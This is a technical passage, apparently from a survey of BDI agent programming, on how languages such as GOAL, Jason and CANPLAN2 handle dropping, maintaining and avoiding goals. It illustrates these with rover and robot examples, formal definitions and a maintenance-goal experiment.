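Here C is empty, so no belief can interrupt a running plan. This helps when the end of a plan matters even after the goal condition holds, as when a plan to collect a rock sample finishes by retracting the drill. But a rover that learns halfway that its goal is impossible will still execute every remaining step it can. The variant can also miss a success. Suppose a badly planned route crosses the site and stops 30 metres beyond it. Under A, the rover drops its goal while crossing the site and stays there. Under A′, it checks only when the route ends, finds that it is not at the site, and plans another trip, although ◇(at site) has been true since the crossing.

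### Three copies of one goal

A perform goal is a special case of A′, written A′(succeeded(*g*), false). The interpreter adds the belief succeeded(*g*) when a plan for the goal *g* runs to completion without an error, so the success condition depends on the plan's execution rather than on the state of the world.

Perform goals and achievement goals differ when an agent has several copies of the same goal. *Operational Behaviour for Executing, Suspending, and Aborting Goals in BDI Agent Systems*, by Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, states that an agent with three identical perform goals executes the task three times, unless plans fail, while an agent with three identical achievement goals may achieve the condition once, twice or three times, depending on its environment. For example, a rover with three perform goals to photograph a rock takes three photographs. If it instead has three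 achievement goals to be at a site, one trip may be enough, because arriving makes all three success conditions true. It may need two or three trips if the interpreter handles the goals one at a time and something pushes the rover off the site in between.

These numbers depend on how goals are recorded as well as on the type of goal. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues note that in the 2008 construct, two copies of a perform goal both disappear when the plan for one of them completes, unless the programmer gives each copy its own identifier. In the GOAL language, the goal base is a set, so adopting the same goal three times leaves a single entry.

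### Blind commitment by default in GOAL

Programmers who use A(*s*, *f*) choose the drop conditions, whereas GOAL, the language that de Boer and colleagues introduce, has one built in. An agent's state consists of a belief base Σ and a goal base Γ, and by definition Σ may not entail any member of Γ. In the accompanying logic, this becomes the axiom Bφ → ¬Gφ, which means that an agent that believes φ does not have φ as a goal. Each ordinary action updates the beliefs and then removes every goal that the new beliefs entail. This is blind commitment, because the agent keeps a goal until it believes the goal is achieved, unless the programmer removes it with the special action drop(φ).

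The paper's example is a shopping agent whose user wants two books, one by Daniel Dennett and one by Michael Bratman. Its goal is the conjunction "Dennett bought and Bratman bought". Any consequence of a goal is also in the goal base unless the agent already believes it, so each purchase is a goal too. Once the agent has bought the Dennett book, that purchase is no longer a goal, but the conjunction and the Bratman purchase still are. The agent cannot buy the Dennett book twice, because its rules for searching, filling the cart and paying each require that buying the book still be a goal.

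If the Dennett is out of print, however, an agent using the default strategy keeps the goal forever. The programmer needs to add a rule that performs drop(Dennett bought) when the agent learns that the book is out of print. Since drop(φ) removes every goal that entails φ, this also removes the conjunction, but the separate goal of buying the Bratman remains.

### Lucky successes and useless subgoals in CANPLAN2

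Sardina and Padgham's language CANPLAN2 uses the Goal construct from the cat example and adds rules for when to check it. Agents written in its two predecessors, CAN and CANPLAN, could keep pursuing a goal after it had come true. In each cycle, a CANPLAN2 agent first executes one step of one intention, then takes in all pending events and sensor readings, and finally updates all its active goals, including those that belong to intentions it did not work on in that cycle. If someone else cleans the room while the robot is busy with another task, the robot drops its cleaning goal at the end of the cycle in which it finds out.

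Sardina and Padgham prove that if an agent starts with no active goal whose success or failure condition it believes to be true, it will have no such goal after any later cycle. The theorem concerns the agent's beliefs and rules out only one kind of wasted effort. An agent may still persist with a goal if it always has a plan it can execute, even if none of its plans ever works.

In CANPLAN2, an agent can also drop a subgoal because she has a better way to achieve the goal it serves, a reason missing from the table of strategies. Suppose an agent wants to quench her thirst and adopts the subgoal of buying a can of soda, but the shop has only water. An agent written in AgentSpeak, a widely used BDI language, may abandon the whole attempt to quench her thirst because her current plan cannot continue. A CAN agent may wait indefinitely for a soda delivery. A CANPLAN2 agent drops the soda subgoal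 and buys water, even though a delivery may still come and she may still like the idea of soda. If no alternative is available, she keeps the subgoal and waits.

Systems differ widely on what an agent should do when it has no usable plan. The 2008 construct assumes that the planning function always returns a plan, so the question doesn't arise. In the design by Thangarajah and colleagues, the agent drops the goal. Braubach and Pokahr argue that an agent should keep some goals even without a plan, such as a goal that can't be pursued until next year, or the wish that one's football team will win. Their agent stops looking for plans but keeps the goal active, so the goal still blocks conflicting goals and can be achieved through someone else's efforts.

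### Commitment strategies as plans in Jason

Jason, an interpreter for an extended AgentSpeak, has no goal base of this kind, and a goal normally ends when a plan for it ends. *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, by Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, shows that a programmer can still implement each commitment strategy by adding a few standard plans. A preprocessor inserts these plans.

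| Pattern | What it adds | When the agent gives up without success |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative | a check for success at the end of each plan | when a plan fails |
| Exclusive backtracking | a new attempt with a plan not yet tried | when no untried plan is usable |
| Blind | a new attempt even if no plan is usable | never |
| Single-minded | a failure condition | when it believes the failure condition |
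| Relativised | a motivation | when it no longer believes the motivation |
| Open-minded | a failure condition and a motivation | in either of these cases |

Their example of an open-minded goal is a robot that must get to the fridge because its owner wants a beer. The program below uses more readable names than the original. In it, `!` marks a goal, `?` checks the belief base, and `+` and `-` mark additions and removals. The context condition follows the colon, and the body follows the arrow.

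| Plan | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `+!at(P) : at(P) <- true` | If the robot is already at P, succeed without doing anything. |
| `+!at(P) : charge(C) & C > 0.2 <- go(P); ?at(P)` | With more than 20% charge, drive to P and then check for arrival. |
| `+!at(P) : true <- !at(P)` | If neither plan above is usable, adopt the goal again. |
| `-!at(P) : true <- !at(P)` | If a plan fails, adopt the goal again. |
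| `+~beer(P) : true <- .dropGoal(at(P), false)` | On learning that there is no beer at P, drop the goal as a failure. |
| `-wanted : true <- .dropGoal(at(P), true)` | When the belief that the owner wants a beer disappears, drop the goal as a success. |

Suppose the robot sets off with 60% charge and finds the kitchen door shut. The action `go` fails, the fourth plan adopts the goal again, and the robot tries again. If its charge falls to 15%, only the third plan is usable. The robot then readopts the goal over and over without moving, because low charge isn't among its drop conditions.

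The second argument of `.dropGoal` determines what happens to the larger plan that needed the robot at the fridge. With `false`, that plan fails, and the robot may try another way to get a beer. With `true`, the plan continues from the step after the goal. If that step is to take a beer out of the fridge, the robot will attempt it from wherever it is, even though its owner has changed his mind. The programmer therefore has to make the larger goal, too, depend on whether the owner still wants a beer.

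The printed program also omits a plan that the declarative pattern requires, `+at(P) : true <- .dropGoal(at(P), true)`. This plan ends the current one as soon as the robot believes it has arrived. The omission hardly matters when the current plan is a single drive, but it would matter in a longer plan that brought the robot to the fridge early on.

### A patrol that never succeeds

Hübner and colleagues use the relativised pattern for a robot that guards a museum. At sunset the belief `night` appears and the robot adopts the goal `patrol`, with `night` as its motivation. The only plan for this goal is to wander about if the battery is charged. The goal is deliberately unachievable because no plan or sensor ever adds `patrol` to the belief base. Each check for success therefore fails, and the robot wanders again. At dawn the belief `night` disappears, and the robot drops the goal as a success.

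The programmer wanted the robot to keep wandering until dawn, and the code does this by giving an achievement goal a success condition that never comes true. Written as a formula, the goal is ◇patrol, which is false on every trace, yet the interpreter reports a success every morning. To tell whether a robot will do something once and then stop, one therefore has to look at the drop conditions, because neither an achievement formula nor a report of success shows this.

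### Half-finished plans

The same museum robot cleans by day, and its cleaning goal shows the risk of dropping a goal in the middle of a plan. When the robot reaches a piece of waste, it picks it up, drives to the bin and puts it in. The goal follows the open-minded pattern, and its motivation is the presence of waste at that spot. If the robot notices straight away that picking up the waste has removed it from the spot, the motivation disappears, and the interpreter ends the goal as a success while the robot is still holding the waste. Variant A′ would avoid this by finishing the plan.

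Another remedy is for the agent to clean up after it stops working on a goal. *Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes between *dropping* a goal, which only halts work on it, and *aborting* it, which also runs a clean-up procedure. In the paper's example, Alice asks a software assistant to help her submit a conference paper. The assistant gets a paper number from the company's registry and asks her manager for permission to publish, but Alice then learns that she cannot travel to the conference. If the assistant merely dropped the goal, the manager would still have a pointless request to deal with and the registry would still list the number. When it aborts the goal, it withdraws the request and tells the registry that the number is obsolete.

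Such a clean-up compensates for earlier actions without undoing them. The manager has already read the request, even if the assistant later withdraws it. Each subgoal has to finish its own clean-up before the goal above it starts cleaning up. In Alice's case, the assistant withdraws the request, which belongs to a subgoal, before it cancels the paper number.

Pausing a goal can also require action. Earlier in the story, Alice puts the paper aside for more urgent work. The assistant withdraws the request and sends a new one when she returns to the paper. In the 2008 construct, by contrast, suspending a goal only freezes its plan, which later resumes where it stopped.

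Harland and colleagues let an agent drop a goal without clean-up when the goal has succeeded or become irrelevant, or in an emergency. Thangarajah and colleagues are stricter about success. If the success condition becomes true during a plan, their agent must clean up without interruption before it removes the goal. The museum robot example suggests that they are right, because a goal can succeed while its plan has left things in disorder. Yet of the languages that Harland and colleagues review, GOAL can only drop goals, and aborting a goal in Jason or Jadex amounts to dropping it. Jason lets programmers write clean-up plans for failures, but `.dropGoal` with `true` doesn't trigger them, and with `false` it triggers only the larger goal's plan.

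### False beliefs and results that do not last

Every drop condition in these systems depends on the agent's beliefs. The final check in Jason, `?at(P)`, looks up a belief rather than taking a new measurement. Under all three commitment strategies, an agent therefore drops a goal that it falsely believes it has achieved. Blind commitment prevents drops caused only by false beliefs about impossibility or about the agent's motivation.

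A false belief that a goal has been achieved can come from the agent's own actions as well as from a faulty sensor. In GOAL, the designer specifies how each action changes the agent's beliefs, and in the same step the interpreter removes any goals that the updated beliefs entail. Suppose that paying for the cart adds the belief that the agent has bought both books, but the bank declines the card. The agent still believes it has the books, so it drops its goals and does nothing more. If the shop later reports the declined payment, the agent can correct its belief, but its goals do not come back unless a rule adopts them again.

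CANPLAN2 is slightly safer. It also adds an action's expected effects to the beliefs, but it reads the sensors before it updates the goals. A sensor reading that contradicts those effects therefore stops the agent from dropping the goal, but only if it arrives in the same cycle.

Failing to notice success does less lasting harm than wrongly believing the goal has been achieved. The agent wastes effort, but it still has the goal and can drop it after a later observation. A programmer who worries about false success can therefore choose a stricter success condition, such as requiring two independent sensors to place the rover at the site. The rover will then do some unnecessary driving when one of the sensors is slow.

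Even when the belief is true, the result may not last. If the rover reaches the site, drops its goal and then slides back down the slope, its goal base no longer contains a goal that would make it climb back up. Sometimes a larger goal makes up for this. In the cat's program, reaching food is a subgoal of no longer being hungry. If someone takes the food away just after the cat arrives, the cat has already dropped the subgoal, and the eating step fails. Because the cat is still hungry, it keeps the larger goal and searches for food again.

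A top-level goal has no such protection, so the programmer has to arrange for the agent to adopt it again. CANPLAN2 has rules that create a goal whenever the agent holds a certain belief. With such a rule, a cleaning robot adopts the goal of a clean room each time it believes that the room is dirty and that it has nothing else to do. Each goal ends when the room is clean. A maintenance goal has this kind of renewal built in.

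## How does an agent keep a condition true?

An agent can drop an achievement goal once its condition holds, but it has to keep a maintenance goal even when there is nothing to do, because the condition may fail later. For example, a rover with a full battery takes no action to keep its charge above 20%, but its program must keep checking the charge. The goal base therefore needs a way to store a goal that is in force but currently produces no behaviour.

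### The waiting state

Thangarajah and colleagues solve this by giving goals four possible states, one of which is for maintenance goals only.

| State | What the agent does about the goal | Goal types |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | considers whether to take it up | all |
| Waiting | checks the condition, without running any plan | maintenance |
| Active | works on it | all |
| Suspended | sets it aside, to reconsider later | all |

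When the agent activates a perform or achievement goal, the goal moves from pending to active. A maintenance goal instead moves from pending to waiting and becomes active only when there is something to repair or prevent.

The full form of a maintenance goal is maintain(*C*, π, *R*, *P*, *S*, *F*). *C* is the condition to keep true, and π is a mechanism for predicting whether *C* will become false. *S* and *F* are success and failure conditions, either of which ends the goal. If the agent believes *C* is false, it adopts the *recovery goal* *R*. If it believes *C* is true but predicts that *C* will become false, it adopts the *preventive goal* *P*. Both *R* and *P* are achievement goals, so the agent plans for them and drops them as it would any other achievement goal. When the agent achieves *R* or *P*, the maintenance goal returns to waiting.

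In one example, a team of robots searches for survivors of an air crash, each with a battery that lasts four hours. A robot called Alpha has a perform goal to search its area and a maintenance goal to keep enough charge for the trip back to base. For most of the day, the search goal is active, or suspended while Alpha helps with a survivor, and the maintenance goal is waiting. The goals change late in the day, when Alpha has 30 minutes of charge left and would need at least 15 minutes to get back to where it stopped searching.

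1. The maintenance goal becomes active. Alpha suspends its search and adopts the achievement goal of being recharged.
2. Alpha charges its battery, achieves this goal and drops it.
3. The maintenance goal returns to waiting, and Alpha resumes its search.

When Alpha has searched the whole area, it has finished all its tasks and drops the search goal. It still has the maintenance goal, which remains waiting because its success and failure conditions are both ⊥ (never true).

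An agent monitors the condition of a waiting maintenance goal but not of a suspended one, although it runs no plan for either. *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) states that suspending a maintenance goal stops the monitoring and aborts any recovery under way. A rover that suspends its battery goal can therefore run its battery flat without trying to recharge.

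### Maintenance with two states

The 2008 construct by van Riemsdijk and colleagues has only active and suspended goals, so there a maintenance goal does its waiting in the suspended state. Their rule is

M(φ) ≡ g({}, {⟨φ, SUSPEND⟩, ⟨¬φ, ACTIVATE⟩}).

The interpreter checks the first set of rules while the goal has a plan and the second set when it doesn't. Let φ be "the charge is at least 20%".

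1. The rover adopts the goal with its battery at 80%. The goal is suspended and has no plan.
2. The charge falls to 19%. The rover now believes ¬φ, so the interpreter activates the goal. The planning function returns a plan to drive to base, plug in, charge to 100% and unplug.
3. On the way, the rover's solar panels raise the charge to 24%, and φ is true again. The first set of rules is empty, so the interpreter doesn't react, and the rover drives on and completes the plan.
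4. The plan is now empty and φ holds, so the interpreter suspends the goal. If φ were still false, the rover would make another plan.

The rover finishes its recovery plan even when it no longer strictly needs to, because if it stopped at 24% and went back to work, it would soon be below 20% again. Stopping early would also require moving ⟨φ, SUSPEND⟩ into the first set and copying ⟨¬φ, ACTIVATE⟩ there. The goal would be suspended with part of its plan left, and the interpreter ignores the second set while any plan remains, so without the copy the goal could never become active again.

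M(φ) has no DROP rule, so the agent keeps the goal for as long as it runs, as the corresponding formula □◇φ requires. For a goal that should end under some condition ψ, van Riemsdijk and colleagues add a rule that drops the goal when ψ holds. They also need a rule that activates the goal when ψ holds, because their interpreter can drop only active goals. A rover that no longer needs its battery goal would briefly activate it to drop it.

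### Recharging below 20% and stopping at 100%

Hübner and colleagues build a maintenance goal in Jason from a belief and a plan that reacts when the belief disappears. They use it to keep their museum robot's battery charged. The program below again uses more readable names and leaves out the plans for blind commitment.

| Program line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `battery_charged.` | Start with the belief that the battery is charged. |
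| `+battery_level(B) : B < 0.2 <- -battery_charged` | When a reading is below 20%, remove this belief. |
| `+battery_level(B) : B = 1.0 <- +battery_charged` | When a reading is 100%, add it. |
| `-battery_charged : true <- !battery_charged` | When the belief disappears, adopt the goal of restoring it. |
| `+!battery_charged : not at(power_supply) <- go(power_supply)` | If the robot is away from the power supply, drive there. |
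| `+!battery_charged : at(power_supply) <- plug_in` | If it is at the power supply, plug in. |

Suppose the robot is patrolling and its charge falls to 19%. It loses the belief `battery_charged`, adopts the goal of restoring it, and drives to the power supply. Driving there does not charge the battery, so the plan's final success check fails. Blind commitment makes the robot adopt the goal again, and this time the plan for plugging in is usable. The retry rule therefore moves the robot from driving to plugging in during an ordinary recharge, as well as handling genuine failures.

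Whether the robot believes `battery_charged` depends on its past charge as well as its current charge. At 50%, it has the belief if the battery is running down from full, but not if it is still charging after a reading below 20%. Engineers call this dependence *hysteresis*, and thermostats use it to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds. With a single threshold of 20%, the robot could unplug at 20%, drive a few metres and have to go back to the charger. The formal definition by Harland and colleagues would allow something close to this, because it uses the maintenance condition as the recovery goal's success condition. Designers who use this definition have to ask for more charge in the recovery goal or rely on the plan to provide it.

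The first line of the program is also necessary because the recovery plan responds to the removal of a belief, and the robot can only remove a belief that it has. If the battery is nearly empty when the program starts, the first reading removes the initial belief and the robot goes to recharge.

The Jason pattern and M(φ) treat missing information differently. M(φ) activates the goal when the agent believes that the condition is false. The Jason plan responds when the agent stops believing that the condition is true, which can happen just because the agent no longer perceives it. A robot with the goal of keeping a door closed might turn its camera away, lose the belief that the door is closed, and go to close it. The battery program, by contrast, updates its belief only when a new reading arrives, so if the sensor stops working while the robot believes the battery is charged, the robot never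 goes to recharge.

The maintenance goal also has to fit in with the robot's other work. Patrolling stops by itself during a recharge, since its plan requires `battery_charged`. Hübner and colleagues intend the robot to suspend its cleaning goal during a recharge and resume it afterwards. But their printed program does the reverse, suspending cleaning when the robot gains the belief `battery_charged` and resuming it when the robot loses that belief.

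The line that reacts to a low battery belongs to no particular goal and applies for as long as the agent runs. That suits a battery, but it is less suitable for a condition that matters only during one task, such as keeping a tray level on the way to a table. In *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, Bordini and Hübner (2026) extend the plan model so that a plan for a goal can contain its own reactive plans. They implemented the extension in Jason and in ASTRA, another agent platform. A programmer could then put the rule for keeping the tray level inside the plan for carrying it.

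### When recovery fails

Suppose the rover runs low on charge and drives to the charger, but another rover is using it. Published designs differ on what should happen to the maintenance goal.

| Design | After a failed recovery attempt | When the agent gives up the maintenance goal |
|---|---|---|
| Thangarajah and colleagues, description of the life cycle | drops the maintenance goal | immediately |
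| Thangarajah and colleagues, formal rules | looks for another plan | when there is no other plan |
| van Riemsdijk and colleagues, M(φ) | makes another plan | never |
| Hübner and colleagues, with blind commitment | tries again, even if no plan is usable | never |
| Harland and colleagues | tries again | when the failure condition holds |

The first two rows come from the same paper. Thangarajah and colleagues first say that the agent drops the maintenance goal when its subgoal fails. Later in the paper, in their formal treatment, they note that this is only one option and have the agent look for an alternative plan before dropping the goal. Harland and colleagues leave the decision to the designer, who can write the failure condition so that the goal ends after one failed attempt, or only when the agent believes it cannot restore the maintained condition.

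Dropping the goal immediately seems wrong for a battery. If the charger were busy for ten minutes, the rover would stop monitoring its battery and would not react the next time its charge ran low. Retrying without pause can also do harm, because each attempt may use some of the remaining charge. An agent could avoid both problems by keeping the maintenance goal and waiting before the next attempt. Giving up makes more sense if the battery is broken, which is the failure condition in Harland and colleagues' example.

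Jason programmers can replace blind commitment with a pattern that lets the robot give up, but after a failed recovery the maintenance rule has no effect until something else charges the battery fully. The rule is triggered when the robot loses the belief `battery_charged`. After the failure, the robot no longer has that belief to lose, so further low readings produce no new recovery goal.

Protecting whatever the recovery depends on can also help. In a scenario by Harland and colleagues, a Mars rover must keep its battery above 30%, and recharging requires some free memory. The rover therefore has a second maintenance goal, to keep enough memory free, which it starts monitoring when the charge falls below 50%. If memory runs low, the rover suspends its exploration, which frees memory, and it may recharge before the charge falls to 30%. The designer has to make this a separate goal because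 recovery plans in this framework can contain actions and achievement goals but not maintenance goals.

### Acting before the condition fails

All the maintenance described so far is reactive. In *proactive* maintenance, the agent predicts that the condition will fail and acts before it does. According to *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012), almost all BDI platforms, including JACK, Jason and Jadex, supported only reactive maintenance, as a compromise between expressive power and tractability. Hübner and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent would need plans for preventing failures as well as their pattern for repairing them.

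Reactive maintenance works for a battery only because the programmer has chosen a condition that can fail without serious consequences. A battery that drops below 20% still has charge left. If a condition such as "the rover is not in a crater" fails even once, the agent may be unable to recover, so it has to use prediction to rule out some of its actions.

*On proactivity and maintenance goals* (Duff, Harland and Thangarajah, 2006) added proactive maintenance to BDI agents. The agent predicts failures from summaries of the resources its goals will need. A summary can include the *necessary* amount, which the agent will use no matter which plans it chooses, and the *possible* amount, the most that any of its known plans would use. If a trip would use too much charge, the rover's preventive goal may be to recharge before it leaves, or to save energy by driving more slowly or postponing less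 important targets. *Maintenance Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Duff, Thangarajah and Harland, 2014) likewise includes both a repair goal and a preventive goal in its definition of a maintenance goal.

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals*, tested the 2006 reactive and proactive methods against two of their own, using the Mars rover scenario from the 2006 paper. The rover moves on a 20 × 20 grid with a charging depot in the centre. Moving to a neighbouring cell uses one unit of charge, and a full battery holds 40. The rover starts at the depot with between 1 and 15 achievement goals, each to visit a randomly chosen cell. Wu and colleagues measured the average charge each method used over 100 runs.

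| Method | Condition to maintain | How the rover decides what to do | Charge used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive, 2006 | charge above 20 | goes to the depot as soon as the condition fails | most |
| Proactive, 2006 | charge above the number of moves back to the depot | recharges first if it would otherwise have to turn back on the way to its next target | second most |
| Reactive with search | charge above 20 | searches over possible sequences of actions | second least |
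| Proactive with search | charge above the number of moves back to the depot | searches over possible sequences of actions | least |

The reactive threshold is 20 because the furthest corner of the grid is 20 moves from the depot, so a rover that turns back with 20 units left can get home from anywhere. From most cells it needs far less. Five moves from the depot, for example, a rover with 20 units has 15 more than it needs to get home, but the 2006 reactive method still sends it back. The proactive condition, by contrast, depends on where the rover is.

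The reactive rule can make the rover use more energy than it needs to. Suppose the rover has to visit cell A, which is 10 cells west and 5 north of the depot, and then cell B, which is 10 west and 4 south. It reaches A after 15 moves, with 25 units left and nine more moves to B. Under the reactive rule, it reaches the threshold after five of those moves and has to turn back, 10 moves from the depot. It recharges and then makes the 14-move trip to B, using 44 units in all. Under the proactive rule, the rover predicts that it will arrive at B with 16 units, two more than it needs to get home, so it goes straight there and uses 24 units in all.

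The two search-based methods use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences and uses random simulations to decide which branches to explore further. The program ran 100 iterations per decision, with 10 simulations in each. The search can predict violations and find moves that serve several goals at once, for instance when one target is on the way to another. The 2006 proactive method assumes that preventive actions do not interact with the agent's other intentions, so it misses such moves. The advantage of searching grew with the number of goals.

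Prediction saved charge both with and without search. It is less clear why reactive maintenance with search did better than the 2006 proactive method, because the recovery rule changed as well as the use of search. In the 2006 reactive method, the rover has to go to the depot when its charge reaches the threshold, whereas in the search-based version it can choose to continue its visits. Some of the advantage may come from this freedom.

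Every method completed all the visits, so the experiment compared efficiency rather than reliability. It also suited proactive maintenance, because each move used exactly one unit of charge, so the rover could calculate its future charge. On soft ground, where a move might use one unit or three, the proactive rover in the example above could run out of charge on its way home from B. Wu and colleagues recommend reactive maintenance with a more cautious threshold when an agent can't predict its consumption reliably.

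### Recovery within *k* undisturbed steps

An agent can have a good recovery plan and still fail because its environment keeps interfering. A cleaner cannot keep a floor clean while people walk across it in muddy boots, but we might still say she maintains it if she cleans it whenever they leave her enough time. *Maintainability* (Nakamura, Baral and Bjäreland, 2000) argues similarly that "stability", a notion from control theory, is too strong a requirement for many agents' maintenance goals.

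Baral, Eiter and colleagues develop a weaker requirement, *k-maintainability*, in *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment*, where *k* is the number of steps without interference that the agent needs. The two-part definition uses a set of starting states, a set *E* of desired states, and a policy that specifies the agent's action in each state.

1. Find every state that the system could get into from a starting state if the agent follows its policy and outside events can happen at any time.
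2. From each of these states, the policy must bring the agent to a state in *E* within *k* steps, provided that no outside event happens during those steps. If an action can have several results, this must be true for all of them.

Suppose a rover has to stay at a site on a slope. The slope has three ledges below the site, and each gust of wind pushes the rover down one ledge.

| Position | What the policy does | Effect of a gust |
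|---|---|---|
| Site | stay | down to ledge 1 |
| Ledge 1 | climb to the site | down to ledge 2 |
| Ledge 2 | climb to ledge 1 | down to ledge 3 |
| Ledge 3 | climb to ledge 2 | none, because a rock wall stops the rover |

This policy satisfies the definition for *k* = 3, because the rover can always get back in three calm steps. It fails for *k* = 2, because gusts can push the rover to ledge 3.

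Under this definition, the rover is guaranteed to get back to the site only if the gusts stop for long enough. If a gust follows every step, a rover on ledge 2 climbs to ledge 1, slides back to ledge 2 and repeats this forever. The formula □◇(at site) is false of that trace, although the policy still satisfies the definition.

If the rock wall were instead a crater that the rover couldn't climb out of, four gusts in quick succession could push the rover from the site into it, so no policy would satisfy the definition for any *k*. The first part of the definition considers all the states that outside events could bring about, however unlikely, because the wind could still trap a rover that has enough time to recover from every ledge.

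An observer can detect a violation of *k*-maintainability, but not of □◇φ, from a finite record of a run, as long as the record shows when outside events happened. Three calm steps in a row without a return to the site would prove that the rover had violated the policy's guarantee. An unconditional three-step deadline would be easier to check, but it would count delays caused by the weather as failures by the rover.

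*A polynomial-time algorithm for constructing k-maintainable policies* (Baral and Eiter, 2004) gives a method that either constructs a suitable policy or shows that none exists. The method runs in polynomial time if the input lists every state. Planning problems usually describe states with variables instead, and 30 yes-or-no variables give about a billion states. With such descriptions, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so every general method takes exponential time in the worst case.

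### Progress on a goal that never finishes

An agent choosing between goals may want to know how far it has got with each one. For an achievement goal, it can estimate how much of the work is done, but a maintenance goal does not move towards completion in the same way. *Estimating the Progress of Maintenance Goals* (Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith, 2015) therefore proposes two measures. *Permanent completeness* estimates how close the goal is to no longer being needed, and *recovery completeness* estimates how far the agent has got in restoring the condition after a failure.

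One example is a Mars rover that has to keep its charge at 30% or more until it has explored a rock and a canyon. At the start, the battery goal is estimated to be 0% permanently complete. Exploring the rock meets one of the two conditions for ending the goal, so the estimate rises to 50%. The rover then finds four targets in the canyon that it has to explore. It has now finished one task out of five, so the estimate falls to 20%.

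The fall is reasonable because the rover now predicts that it will need its battery for longer. The estimate is still rough because it gives equal weight to tasks that may take very different amounts of effort. Harland and colleagues let designers weight the tasks, but designers must then know in advance which will take longer.

Recovery completeness is simpler to define, because recovery is an achievement goal. When the charge falls below 30%, the measure drops to 0%, and it returns to 100% when the rover has restored the charge. In between, the agent can estimate progress from the effects it has achieved or the resources it has used. For a single resource, let *U* be the amount used so far, *N* the least that the agent still needs, and *P* the most that it may still need. The two estimates are

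*U* / (*U* + *N*) and *U* / (*U* + *P*).

If recovery has used 80 units of some resource and needs between 20 and 70 more, it is somewhere between 80/150 (about 53%) and 80/100 (80%) complete. With several resources, the agent takes a weighted average. Harland and colleagues acknowledge that using resources isn't the same as making progress, because an agent can use a lot of them on a plan that fails.

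These estimates can help the agent schedule its work. If the rover in the example has already had to recharge once and its battery goal is only half complete, it may drive more slowly to the canyon. Harland and colleagues also describe a rover that has one measurement left when its charge approaches the 30% limit. If it estimates that the charge will fall no lower than 27%, it may finish the measurement before recharging. That violates □(charge ≥ 30%) but is compatible with the reactive version of the goal.

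Permanent completeness depends on the goal having an end condition. Alpha's battery goal has no end condition that could come true, so its permanent completeness would stay at 0% however long the robot ran. Neither measure assesses how well the agent has kept the condition true. Two Mars rovers that have explored the same rock both score 50%, even if one has never dropped below 30% charge and the other has spent half the day below that level. To tell them apart, a designer would have to record something else, such as the number of failures or the total time below the limit.

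## How does an agent avoid a forbidden state?

An avoidance goal seldom has a plan of its own. A rover sometimes has to drive to a charger to maintain its battery, but it usually doesn't have to go anywhere to stay out of craters. An avoidance goal instead affects behaviour by ruling out actions and plans that the program would otherwise choose for its other goals. In the personal assistant example, Dastani and colleagues expect programmers to combine the rule "no booking before the budget has approval" with a separate goal to book the trip. The booking goal supplies the plans, and the rule keeps the assistant from booking too early.

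A rover may be unable to recover from a fall into a crater, so the agent has to predict the result of an action before taking it.

### Looking ahead *n* steps

In an agent language such as GOAL, several rules can make actions available at the same time, and the interpreter usually picks one arbitrarily. Before it picks, a lookahead filter uses the program's model of the world to simulate what could follow each action, and removes the action if every continuation breaks the constraint. For the goal □¬ψ and a horizon of *n* steps, the filter keeps an action only if the agent could follow it with *n* − 1 further actions such that ψ is false in all *n* resulting states. With a horizon of one step, the filter checks only the state immediately after the action.

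The same filter can handle other temporal formulas if the program runs a monitor over the simulated states. The filter then removes an action if the monitor outputs "false" on every continuation. For example, booking travel without approval immediately falsifies (¬*travel booked*) U *budget approved*. The filter never removes an action because of a plain achievement goal, since no finite run can refute ◇φ, so it does not make the agent pursue such goals. A programmer can also add preferences, such as for short routes, which rank the remaining actions without removing any.

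How well the filter works depends on the horizon. Suppose a rover on a plain has to reach a site on the far side of a crater. Its rules allow it to take the road round the rim or drive straight towards the site, down a slope of loose sand. Once on the slope, it slides one position further down at every step, even if it brakes. If it drove straight from the plain, it would pass through the upper slope, then the lower slope, and then enter the crater.

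| Horizon | Simulated states after driving straight ahead | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | upper slope | keeps the action |
| 2 steps | upper slope, lower slope | keeps the action |
| 3 steps | upper slope, lower slope, crater | removes the action |

With a two-step horizon, the rover may therefore drive onto the slope. From there, it correctly predicts that every action leads to the lower slope and then into the crater, so the filter removes them all. This doesn't help, because the rover slides even when it does nothing. With a three-step horizon, it would have predicted the fall one step earlier and taken the rim road.

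The horizon has to cover the longest delay between the agent's last chance to avoid the forbidden state and its arrival there. If the model is deterministic and has *m* states outside the forbidden region, *m* steps are always enough. A safe run of *m* steps contains *m* + 1 states, so it must visit some state twice, and the agent could repeat the loop between those two visits forever. But long searches take a lot of computation. With four actions available in each state, there are 64 sequences of three actions and more than a million sequences of ten.

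For a small model, the program can instead find the dangerous states in advance by working backwards. It marks the crater, then repeatedly marks any state from which every action leads to a marked state, until there is nothing new to mark. In the example, it marks the lower slope and then the upper slope, but not the plain, because the rim road is a way out. After that, a one-step check is enough to keep the rover safe. If an action can have several results, the program must treat it as dangerous when any of them is a marked state.

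Dastani and colleagues assume in their proofs that a condition never lapses while the agent maintains it. They call this assumption realistic because there are already proposals for implementing maintenance goals with lookahead. But as the slope example shows, the assumption holds only if the lookahead horizon is long enough. The agent's model also has to be right, since a rover that doesn't know the sand is loose would drive onto the slope however far it looked ahead.

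### When every plan breaks the constraint

Suppose a rockfall closes the rim road, so that the only remaining routes to the site go through the crater. The filter removes all of them, but the goal of reaching the site stays in the goal base. A single-minded agent drops goals it believes are impossible, but reaching the site is still physically possible. Unless the programmer makes "no permitted plan" a drop condition, the rover will keep its goal and stay where it is.

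Sometimes the agent should wait. The assistant that can't book travel today may be able to after the next budget meeting. If waiting won't help, the agent has to revise the achievement goal or relax the constraint.

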